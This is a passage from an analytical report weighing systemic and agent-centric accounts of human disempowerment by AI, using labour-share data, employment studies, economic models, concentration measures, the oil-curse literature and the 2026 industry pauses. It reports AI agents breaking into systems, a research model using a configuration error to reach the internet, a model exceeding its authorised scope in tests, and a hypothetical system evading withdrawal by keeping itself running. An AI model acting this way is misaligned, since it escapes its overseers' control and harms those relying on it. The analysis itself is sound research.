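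| Share of planted errors that people catch | Stays high | Falls because people lack time or skill | Falls because AI systems mislead them |
| Attempts to reverse an AI system's decision | Usually succeed | Fail more often because of costs, rules or lost expertise | Fail because the system evades the order |
| Good options that an AI system leaves off a shortlist | Few, with no clear pattern | Omissions suit the institution's targets and harm outsiders | Omissions suit the system's own aims, against the institution's wishes |
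| Firms that keep people in charge of decisions | Keep up with rivals | Fall further behind | No clear prediction |

Reversal rates would be especially useful because they measure what people can still bring about, but researchers would need to collect them carefully. Suppose, in another invented example, that ten of 200 public agencies try to withdraw an AI system and nine succeed. The 90% success rate may overstate how many agencies could withdraw, because perhaps only those that still had experienced staff tried. If an auditor instead picked 20 agencies at random, ordered each to work without its AI system for a week, and found that only eight could manage, the estimate would fall to 40%.

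The auditor should also record the reason for each of the 12 failures, because an overall failure rate would not distinguish failures caused by lost expertise from those caused by an AI system secretly keeping itself running. Even one failure of the second kind would be strong evidence for the agent-centric account.

The results would be more credible if they didn't come from the agencies' own suppliers. Anthropic has started to let outsiders study how people use Claude. In a 2026 pilot, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR chose their own questions, and Anthropic's tool applied them to samples of about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers saw only aggregated results. Anthropic agreed not to block findings it disliked, though it could still remove material for reasons such as privacy, confidentiality or preventing misuse.

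The pilot excluded data from Anthropic's team, enterprise and API customers, so it left out most of the delegation that companies and public bodies arrange through those services. Each study also drew a fresh random sample, so researchers could study whether people in general push back against Claude, but not whether a particular person or office pushes back less after two years. To measure override and reversal rates over time, they would need institutions' own records, detailed enough to distinguish recommendations accepted because they were good from those accepted because nobody checked them.

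## Income, employment and market concentration

Governments have measured pay and employment for decades, so economic evidence depends less on what AI companies choose to publish than usage data does. Supporters of the systemic account are especially interested in labour's share of income, the part of total income that people earn by working.

Wages give people money to spend, so companies have a reason to make what people want. Being needed for work also gives people bargaining power. Nurses who could close a hospital by striking have some say in how it treats them. If machines did the nursing, the state could replace the nurses' pay with an allowance, but the nurses could no longer bargain by threatening to strike.

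Labour's share of income is a better indicator of workers' spending power than of their bargaining power. If a factory doubles its profits by raising prices, its workers' share of the income falls, but a strike would cost the owner more than before. Judging whether people are becoming less necessary also requires looking at how much work they still do.

### Labour's share in the official figures

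Two American government series measure labour's share, and both have reached record lows. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) series covers businesses outside farming, and the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives its latest value. The Commerce Department series covers the whole economy, and Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, reports its figures.

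| Series | Pay it includes | Peak | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS, since 1947 | Employees, plus an estimate for the self-employed | 66.2% (1960) | 53.0% |
| Commerce Department, since 1929 | Employees | About 58% (1970) | 49.6% |

Small movements in these figures mean little because the figures are often revised. BLS first put the second quarter of 2026 at 52.9% and then at 52.8%. If 53.0% is the lowest value since 1947, as the Tribune reports, the bureau must have since revised the second quarter upwards. The figures also depend on how income is classified. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute told the Wall Street Journal that many partners in law firms and hedge funds receive their pay as business profits, which the Commerce Department doesn't count as labour income. She thinks this explains only part of the decline, which she attributes mainly to workers lacking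 the leverage to bid up their wages.

Most of the decline happened before generative AI. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a November speech that the BLS share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). A chart in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows that it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. Kulveit and colleagues' figure of around 60% for the past century therefore fits the post-war decades better than the present, unless they are using a different measure. Economists usually blame the long decline on cheaper computers, imports, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the growth of a few very productive companies.

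The fall since the beginning of 2025 has been steep, and its timing fits AI better. But the figures don't look like the result of machines replacing people. Labour's share depends on three things:

labour's share = hourly pay ÷ (output per hour × price of output)

If AI were doing people's work on a large scale, output per hour should rise unusually fast and hours worked should fall. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.7% in the second quarter of 2026, and output per hour rose at 1.4%. Labour's share fell because the price of what businesses produced rose at an annual rate of 7.0%. If prices had been steady, labour's share would have risen.

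The figures for the year to that quarter are similar. In the business sector including farms, hourly pay rose by 3.6%, output per hour by 2.1% and prices by 4.7%. Output per hour outside farming has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since 1947, so this growth was not unusual. Hours worked rose slightly. In the third quarter output per hour grew at a rate of 3.6% while hours barely changed, which is closer to what automation would produce. But one quarter is weak evidence, since growth in output per hour was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and then slowed to 1.6%.

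AI may also have lowered labour's share of income by raising the profits of the companies that build it. Domestic corporate profits before tax were 23.4% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, and their share of domestic income reached a record 13.2%, compared with an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic. Information-technology companies now earn about 30% of the profits of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from less than 20% before the pandemic. These companies employ few people for their size. Alphabet earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth as many employees. When a company buys a billion dollars' worth of chips, income shifts towards the chip maker's shareholders even if the chips don't replace any workers.

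Loukas Karabarbounis, an economist at the University of Minnesota, suggests that AI could also reduce labour's share of income without reducing employment. If AI can do some of the tasks that highly paid people used to do, a computer science graduate may still find a job, but at a lower salary than she expected.

Owners' share of income has risen by less than the fall in workers' share suggests. Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* cites estimates that nearly 17 cents of every dollar of gross income goes to replacing worn-out equipment and about another 10 cents to taxes. Computers wear out quickly, so an economy that buys more of them spends more on replacing them. After subtracting replacement spending and taxes, profits, interest and rents have risen from about 17% of net income in 2000 to 22.6%.

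The earlier table of warning signs treated a fall in labour's share of income as weak evidence for the systemic account. The actual fall is even weaker evidence, because it began two decades before generative AI and people are working about as many hours as before. It supports power concentration somewhat more, since much of the income labour lost has gone to shareholders. One investment strategist quoted in the Wall Street Journal article expects politicians to push back if the share keeps falling sharply. Successful pushback would be evidence against the idea that people lose influence along with their wages.

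### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment figures for particular groups can show effects that national averages hide. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. They counted the full-time employees of the same firms, between 3.5 and 5 million people, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do.

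Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it rose by about 4%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses from AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three.

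The paper's headline figure of 19% compares these two changes. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in November 2022, there are now 89. If their numbers had grown as fast as those of young people in less exposed jobs, there would be 110, and 89 is 19% less than that. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. The same calculation gave a gap of 15% in July 2025. Older workers in exposed jobs have no comparable gap.

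The gap arose mainly because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed those they had, and they did not noticeably change base pay. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

Critics offered other explanations as soon as the first version of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues appeared in 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Higher rates make it expensive to expand, and the easiest way for a company that stops expanding to save money is to stop hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains after they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and after they exclude technology firms and computing jobs. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked.

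Education is harder to account for. The gap shrinks when the researchers compare occupations with similar education requirements. This may be because graduates have fared badly in recent years for reasons unrelated to AI. Or it may be because AI is best at the written, teachable knowledge that people acquire at university, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

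Employment of exposed and less exposed workers had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. By November 2022 exposed occupations had roughly returned to their earlier position, so the later decline isn't just a return to normal. But the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs and includes only firms that survived the whole period.

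SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. It dates the effects from 2022, which is a problem for the AI explanation because ChatGPT was released only at the end of that year. Several studies of workers of all ages find no general decline in jobs exposed to AI. The Stanford study also finds no general decline, so these studies don't contradict it, but they limit what its result could mean for labour as a whole.

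Nearly all of this work correlates employment with a measure of what AI could do in each occupation, or of how people use it there. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that such a measure doesn't show whether a given employer replaced anyone. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would help, but companies that adopt it early may have been growing faster anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

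Even if AI caused the entire decline in junior jobs, the finding would barely separate the two accounts, because supporters of both expect companies to buy AI that does useful work. The decline would matter more to the systemic account if it later left institutions without experts. A law firm that stops hiring trainees in 2026 may have few partners in 2045 who can tell whether an AI system has misread a contract. Researchers could check for this by giving the planted-error tests described earlier to firms that cut junior hiring and to similar firms that didn't.

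### A model in which automation shrinks the economy

Rising labour productivity usually makes a country richer, even when some workers lose out. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2017) describes conditions under which it could leave later generations poorer. In the paper's model, this happens without any machine disobeying people or anyone intending the result.

The model depends on software lasting. Programmers earn good money while writing it, but the old code keeps working, so companies need less new code and fewer people to write it. For example, once a chess program could beat every living player, nobody needed to pay for another program to do so. As wages fall, young people save less. Their savings pay for the next generation's machines and buildings, so the economy gradually has less capital.

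A much simpler model with invented numbers shows how this can outweigh a gain in productivity. Each generation works when young and lives off its investments when old. Output equals productivity multiplied by the square root of the amount of machinery. Workers receive half the output as wages and save a fixed fraction, which pays for the next generation's machinery. The retired owners of the machinery receive the other half and spend all of it.

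Now suppose new software raises productivity by 20%, but half of the workers' share of output goes to the software's owners, who are also retired. The first generation has as much machinery as before, so output rises from 100 to 120, but its wages fall from 50 to 30, a quarter of output. It therefore saves 60% as much as its parents did, and the second generation has 60% as much machinery.

| Generation | Output | Wages | Output with a transfer | Income of the young with a transfer |
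|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| First | 120 | 30 | 120 | 60 |
| Second | 93 | 23 | 131 | 66 |
| Third | 82 | 20 | 138 | 69 |
| Eventually | 72 | 18 | 144 | 72 |

In the last two columns, the government taxes the software's income and gives it to young people, which restores their half of the output. They save enough to replace the machinery and add to it, and the economy ends up 44% larger instead of 28% smaller. Retired people also end up richer than they were before the software arrived, because they keep half of a larger output.

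Benzell and colleagues likewise find that redistribution can prevent the decline if carefully aimed at particular skill groups and generations. Blunter policies can make matters worse. The earlier version of *Robots Are Us* gives the examples of limiting intellectual property rights and restricting the supply of labour, while the 2017 version mentions requiring technology to be open source. An open-source requirement could reduce what people earn from writing code without giving money to those who would save it.

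The result depends heavily on who saves. In the simple model, suppose the software's owners invest the same fraction of their software income that young people invest of their wages. Output then rises to 144 without any transfer, but wages are 36, still below the original 50, and the gains go to the owners. That would be power concentration rather than general impoverishment, and it looks closer to the present, when technology companies are investing enormous sums.

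Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, defends the assumption that generations have separate finances and criticises a rival model that has a single agent instead of overlapping generations. If one person owned everything and lived indefinitely, she would regain her lost wages as profit, and her savings need not fall. He argues that the single-agent model therefore leaves out the main danger, that automation enriches people alive now at the expense of later generations.

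The mechanism in *Robots Are Us* is easy to confuse with the "demand collapse" that Imas describes in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, in which most people can't afford what companies produce, the few who can already have all they want, and companies cut production. A demand collapse requires rich people whose wants run out. In *Robots Are Us*, the economy can shrink even if everyone wants more, because it has less capital.

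*Robots Are Us* presents a model in which software can leave later generations poorer. This decline meets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for a structural risk, because a single company that refused to use the software would change almost nothing, and a single worker who saved more would not rescue the next generation. But the model shows only that the decline is possible, and a poorer generation could still govern itself. The decline would lead to permanent disempowerment only if the state also stopped responding to people who have little money and whose work it doesn't need. Otherwise, they could vote to have money transferred to them.

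### How to measure concentration

A few companies supply much of what AI depends on, and the usual way to measure such concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To calculate it, one squares each company's percentage share of a market and adds the results. Suppose four companies sell 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a country's AI services:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The index would be 1,000 for ten equal companies and 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring market shares gives large companies extra weight, so if the two smallest companies here merged, the index would rise to 3,400 even if their combined sales stayed the same. In their 2023 merger guidelines, American competition authorities called markets above 1,800 highly concentrated.

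The concentration index depends on how the market is defined, and could differ between chips, data centres, frontier models and the products built on those models. Twenty companies might sell AI assistants for accountants, with an index of 500, while all renting the same model from a supplier that might itself depend on one chipmaker. Spending is a poor substitute for market share, since a company can spend heavily on data centres and still fail to attract customers. Profits are also a poor substitute, because the 30% of S&P 500 earnings that goes to information-technology companies is spread among many firms, and much of it comes from products other than AI.

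In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026) explains why these markets could become more concentrated, drawing partly on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra. Training a model takes data and computing power, and companies that already have more of both get better results from their next investment. AI also helps develop better AI, so a leader may be able to extend its lead. Barr also describes how competition could instead turn AI into a cheap commodity that any small business can use, and he doesn't predict which will happen.

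The main evidence for the second possibility is that outsiders catch up quickly. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best of these trail the leading closed models by about four months. A company that charged too much or behaved badly would lose customers to free models that are nearly as good. But running a free model still requires chips. If three companies owned most of the world's data centres, they could run millions of copies of a model while everyone else ran thousands, and the four-month lag would understate their advantage.

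### What concentration changes

Most of the evidence so far suggests that one danger or the other exists. Market concentration, by contrast, changes how large the dangers are, and it affects each account differently.

Market concentration in AI makes power concentration more likely because fewer people have to agree before they can use AI to control everyone else, and fewer people could refuse. If one company runs the AI for a country's courts, army and tax office, a dictator needs the cooperation of only that company's board of directors.

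Market concentration could weaken the systemic account by making it easier for companies to agree on limits. An agreement among four companies requires trust between six pairs of rivals, compared with 190 pairs among twenty companies. A few large companies can also watch each other closely and afford to lose some sales. The pricing agents described earlier kept prices high partly because each expected the others to respond to a price cut, and companies could enforce a safety agreement in a similar way.

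This argument has two gaps. First, if the leading companies agreed to stop improving their models for a year, developers of open-weight models could catch up in about four months and then overtake them, unless the open-weight developers' progress had depended on learning from the leaders. Second, Kulveit and colleagues worry mostly about competition among AI's customers. Even if every hammer maker bought its robots from the same monopoly, Hammer Co. would still have to replace its workers to match its rivals' prices. The monopoly might slow this by charging more, but would have no particular reason to.

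Market concentration matters to the agent-centric account because copies of one model share its faults. Suppose each company's models have an independent 10% chance of a hidden aim that no test detects. With five suppliers, there is about a 41% chance that at least one has the fault, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five do. With a single supplier, there is a 10% chance that every AI system in the country has it. Concentration therefore makes it less likely that some misaligned system exists, but much more likely that no trustworthy system is available to detect the misalignment.

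Real suppliers use similar data and training methods, so their faults are less independent than this. Regulators should still account for shared models when they measure concentration. Five insurers with equal shares have a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,000. If four of them use claims agents from the same model family and the fifth uses another, the index for model families is 80² + 20², or 6,800. The second figure better indicates how far a single misaligned model could reach. Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack, for example, were copies of one model.

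A rise in concentration among AI suppliers should increase concern about power concentration and the worst agent-centric outcomes. It could raise or lower the systemic danger, but the effect is probably small while AI's customers continue to compete with one another. A researcher could check this by comparing industries where one supplier provides nearly all the AI with industries where several do, to see whether companies in the first group keep people in charge of more decisions.

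### Who owns what AI earns

Davidson's main economic objection to gradual disempowerment was that people would still own the companies and data centres after AI had taken over the work. A fairly small group owns them now. Barr reports that the richest 10% of American households hold 59% of wealth and the richest 0.1% hold 15%, while the poorer half hold less than 3%.

If wages disappeared and all income followed the present distribution of wealth, the poorer half of households would receive less than 3% of it. In 2024, the poorest fifth alone received about 3%. The real distribution would differ, because much of people's wealth is in their homes, and because shares in AI companies could grow faster than other assets. Many workers own some shares through their pensions, so they would not lose everything. But it is clear enough that most people would lose economic power and a few would gain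 it, as Davidson expects.

For everyone to lose power through the economy, AI systems would have to keep income that no person could claim. A 2026 entry in the *'tech economics' directory* on gwern.net lists Andon Market, a boutique that bills itself as San Francisco's first "AI-owned" shop. That description is not evidence of legal ownership, since an AI system might choose the stock and set the prices while a company with human shareholders held the lease and the bank account. Such an arrangement would fit Davidson's view that people can keep the profits without supervising the work.

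One test of who owns such a shop is who would receive the money if it closed. If its human backers could withdraw all the money whenever they liked, they own the shop for the purposes of Davidson's argument. If they had agreed to leave the profits in the business permanently, and only the AI system could spend them, the shop would be a small counterexample, although a court could probably still return the money to people.

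This might happen on a larger scale even if the law does not recognise AI systems as owners. A foundation has no shareholders, and its trustees must use its money for a stated purpose. Suppose a founder dies and leaves a foundation $10 billion to advance science. Its trustees let an AI system manage the investments and grants. The system does well, and after twenty years they approve whatever it proposes. People would still hold every legal office, but none of them could take the money for themselves, and perhaps none would know enough to redirect it.

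Tax authorities and company registers could look for such cases by recording how much income goes to organisations in which nobody has a personal claim to the profits and AI makes most of the spending decisions. If that income stayed close to zero while AI's total earnings grew, Davidson's objection would look stronger. If that income grew faster than the income of human shareholders, he would have to explain why competition and taxation had not stopped it.

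## How institutions behave under competition and without dependence on citizens

Economic statistics can show that workers receive a smaller share of a country's income, but not how the government treats them afterwards. Some governments have relied on oil revenue for decades and need little tax from their citizens, so their record is a partial test of the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that a state serves its citizens because it needs them.

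The systemic account also claims that competition makes careful organisations less careful. Several AI companies tested that claim in 2026 by slowing down while competing.

### Whether oil makes states less democratic

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) studied 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Most earlier evidence came from case studies of the Middle East, where nearly every government was authoritarian, so researchers could not separate the effect of oil from that of religion or colonial history.

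Ross scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and measured oil wealth as the value of fuel exports divided by GDP. He then estimated an equation that, in simplified form, looks like this:

democracy now = a × oil + b × minerals + c × democracy five years ago + other factors

The other factors included average income, the Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Because the equation includes the earlier score, it mainly tests whether oil-rich states became less democratic over the next five years than otherwise similar states. They did, as did exporters of other minerals. Ross could use only 58% of the possible observations because of gaps in the data.

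Ross considered three explanations. A government with oil money can tax citizens lightly and spend generously, so citizens have less reason to demand a say. It can also pay for larger security forces. Or the country may get rich without the schooling and skilled jobs that usually come with growth, and so lack workers with the skills to bargain with elites. He found at least limited support for all three.

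The explanations based on taxes and skilled work are close to the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe, because in both, people lose influence when the state can do without what they provide. But Ross also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation had ever led people in the Middle East to demand democracy. Heavy taxes there had caused revolts, but the rebels did not ask for parliaments.

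Democracy scores are more useful here than welfare statistics because the systemic account is about lost influence, and these scores measure whether people can hold their government to account. A ruler who builds free hospitals to keep people quiet may serve them quite well by most welfare statistics, even if they can't hold the ruler to account.

### The case against the oil curse

Ross's result depends on comparing countries with one another. Suppose one country exports oil worth 40% of its GDP and scores 1 for democracy every year, while another exports no oil and scores 9 every year. Comparing the two makes oil look very bad for democracy. But comparing each country with its own past, which statisticians call a fixed-effects analysis, shows no effect, because neither country's oil exports nor its democracy score changed. Oil may have kept the first country authoritarian, or a colonial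 army may have left it that way before oil production began.

In a footnote, Ross reports that oil and minerals were no longer statistically significant in a fixed-effects version. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo focused on this problem in their reappraisal, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Their data went back as far as 1800, which let them observe countries before those countries relied on oil or minerals. They followed each country over time and compared it with countries in the same region that had few resources. Greater reliance on resources did not make countries more authoritarian, and many versions of the analysis suggested that it made them more democratic.

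Their method accounts better for differences between countries that existed before the oil, but it relies on changes in a country's score. If oil money helps a dictator survive for forty years, the score stays low throughout and the method detects little. Foreign companies also kept most of the money from oil for much of the period since 1800, and the argument about taxes applies only when the money reaches the government.

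Later findings are more qualified. In *Oil and Democracy in Russia*, Treisman finds that in countries with an established oil industry, even large increases in mineral income have only a minor effect on the political regime. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning showing that Latin American countries with oil were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that their dictatorships were more likely to become democracies. Ross concludes in his literature review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, that oil makes authoritarian regimes more durable and increases certain kinds of corruption.

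These findings are compatible if oil money mostly helps authoritarian rulers keep power they already have. It would then do much less harm in a country that was democratic before the money arrived.

### Norway and Botswana

Norway is the usual example. In Ross's figures, mostly for 1995, its fuel exports were worth 13.5% of GDP, between Syria's and Iran's. But Norwegians had a parliament, competitive elections and a capable civil service long before they found large amounts of oil in 1969, and they have kept them. Botswana, a less familiar case, had the highest mineral exports on Ross's list, at 35% of GDP, and has held contested elections since independence in 1966.

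Norway shows that strong institutions can withstand a large income from oil, which is mildly encouraging for the old democracies among the countries that lead in AI. However, the Norwegian state has always needed its citizens. Most of them work outside the oil industry and pay high taxes, and the government relies on them to run its schools, hospitals and army. Norway's experience therefore can't show whether strong institutions would withstand the loss of nearly everyone's economic role.

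### How far the comparison carries to AI

Even the richest oil state has to recruit soldiers, police, clerks, engineers and doctors. Kulveit and colleagues argue that every abusive state in history has depended on people in this way, which left people some influence and meant that the system eventually collapsed if it failed to meet their basic needs. AI could remove this dependence by doing those jobs.

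If oil money makes states somewhat less responsive to their citizens, AI could make them much less responsive. Finding that oil money has no such effect would be only partly reassuring, because no state has ever been able to do without its people's taxes and their work at the same time.

The Gulf states are also a counterexample to the simplest version of the claim. Foreign workers do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and neither state gives them a vote. Both states need these workers as a group, but an employer can easily replace any one of them. Being needed may therefore protect people only when they can also organise or refuse to work. Many people could lose that protection well before AI did all the work.

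The table of warning signs lists worse treatment of citizens by states that need them less as moderate evidence for the systemic account. The evidence from oil states is weaker, because researchers still disagree about whether the effect exists. It favors the systemic account by a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.2.

### How AI companies slowed down in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment that could have required it to hold back a model even if its competitors carried on. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, says the company replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". His explanation closely matches the reasoning that the systemic account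 predicts.

In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause and that OpenAI said democratic governments should set the rules, but neither company was offering to stop.

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down after their agents' break-ins over the summer. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety. The company said it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, and *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*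 (Axios, 2026) reports that it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old jobs.

By then the leading companies had signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours.

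About a week later, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of agents to look for other ways out. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, and the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

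At the end of September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. The next day, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) argues for slowing down but calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable". Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to research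 how to make later models more capable.

| Measure | Length | What prompted it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Attack on Hugging Face | Training resumed |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Several weeks | Its models' unauthorised actions | Teams had to meet security criteria to return |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | A model reached the internet | Training resumed on 1 October |
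| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release cancelled | The model exceeded its scope in tests | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic | Training due to start in January |

### What the pauses cost

Rivals did gain ground in the autumn. According to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*, Google said on 28 October that its Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which OpenAI and Anthropic had led for most of the year. Daily spending on Google's models later passed spending on Anthropic's on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. The Japanese site Gigazine (2026) reports that this was the first time that year.

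It is much harder to show that the pauses caused this. Gigazine notes that Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon matched Anthropic's models on a coding test at about half the cost per task. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) also suggests that price mattered. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 50% in the third quarter, down from 140% in an earlier quarter. In a survey of 200 companies, cheaper open-weight models had risen from 23% to more than a third of businesses' AI use. A few weeks without training would probably affect products months later, so the autumn's rankings may be poor evidence of the pauses' effects.

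Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that Anthropic's latest training delay hurt the company much. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose by about 7% on the day it announced the delay, though index funds also had to buy them that day. Nobody outside Anthropic knew the original start date or can check when training begins. *Same Song, New Ticker* still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already mentioned the delay in its October filing to investors, where a false statement carries legal risk.

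Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the earlier example of two racing companies, a six-week stop would cut company B's chance of winning from a half to a quarter. But unlike that race, the market that autumn was not winner-takes-all, since several companies kept their customers even as their rankings changed.

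### Whether rivals can coordinate

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have made some progress towards common rules. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that they were already discussing a safety standards body before Amodei's September essay. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, also in The Information, reports that they hope to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight.

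CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Zvi, in *AI #197*, says OpenAI will allow at least some form of them.

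An agreement to slow down also needs a measure of progress. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its base models has changed over time and has asked others to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as models improve. Rivals could agree on how fast it may fall, but they would need to test it on the same text and let outsiders check the results. A company could also make its agents much more capable through later training, which the figure would not capture.

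No binding rules exist yet. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), an Axios reprint, notes that there were no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a revised federal bill called the FRONTIER Act.

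David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. Even if Amodei is sincere, Sacks may be right that large companies would benefit. A safety agreement that also shut out new competitors could lower the systemic danger by reducing the pressure to cut corners, but raise the risk of power concentration by leaving a few companies in charge.

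Coordination among American companies may also gain too little time. Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects an international agreement to be necessary. Amodei estimates that Chinese companies are at most 6 to 12 months behind in most cases.

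### Two readings of the restraint

On one reading, 2026 counts against the systemic account. Critch's production web needs companies that competition prevents from holding back, yet two of the industry's fiercest competitors stopped valuable work more than once without any law requiring it, and neither collapsed. Anthropic says its winter delay did not follow an incident. *Same Song, New Ticker* also notes that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, before the summer's disclosures. Amodei later said the company had probably lost "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead as a result.

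On the other reading, the year went much as the systemic account would predict. Anthropic gave up its firmest commitment because of competition. Most of the pauses followed visible trouble caused by agents, lasted days or weeks, and ended when the pausing company chose to end them. Companies that believed they could safely slow down alone would have less need to ask for a law that binds everyone.

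There is also indirect evidence that competition had already weakened caution. The Indian Express describes a new essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had been sceptical that AI would escape human control because they expected institutions to manage it. They now acknowledge that companies have put basic controls in place less well than they expected. No one has shown how much of this was due to competition and how much to ordinary carelessness.

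The second reading seems somewhat better, because pausing after a break-in can save a company money. Suppose a company would lose $100 million by stopping for two weeks, but thinks carrying on has a 10% chance of causing an incident that would cost it $2 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. The expected cost of carrying on is $200 million, so even an owner who cared only about profit would stop. Only a pause that costs the company more than it saves tests whether caution can survive competition.

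A slow loss of human influence would give companies no such reason to stop. If an insurer's staff forget how to assess claims, its AI supplier gains a customer that can't leave. The pauses of 2026 were responses to agents that broke into computers, or to fears about the security and alignment of particular models, so they provide almost no evidence about whether a company would give up revenue because people were coming to depend on a product that worked.

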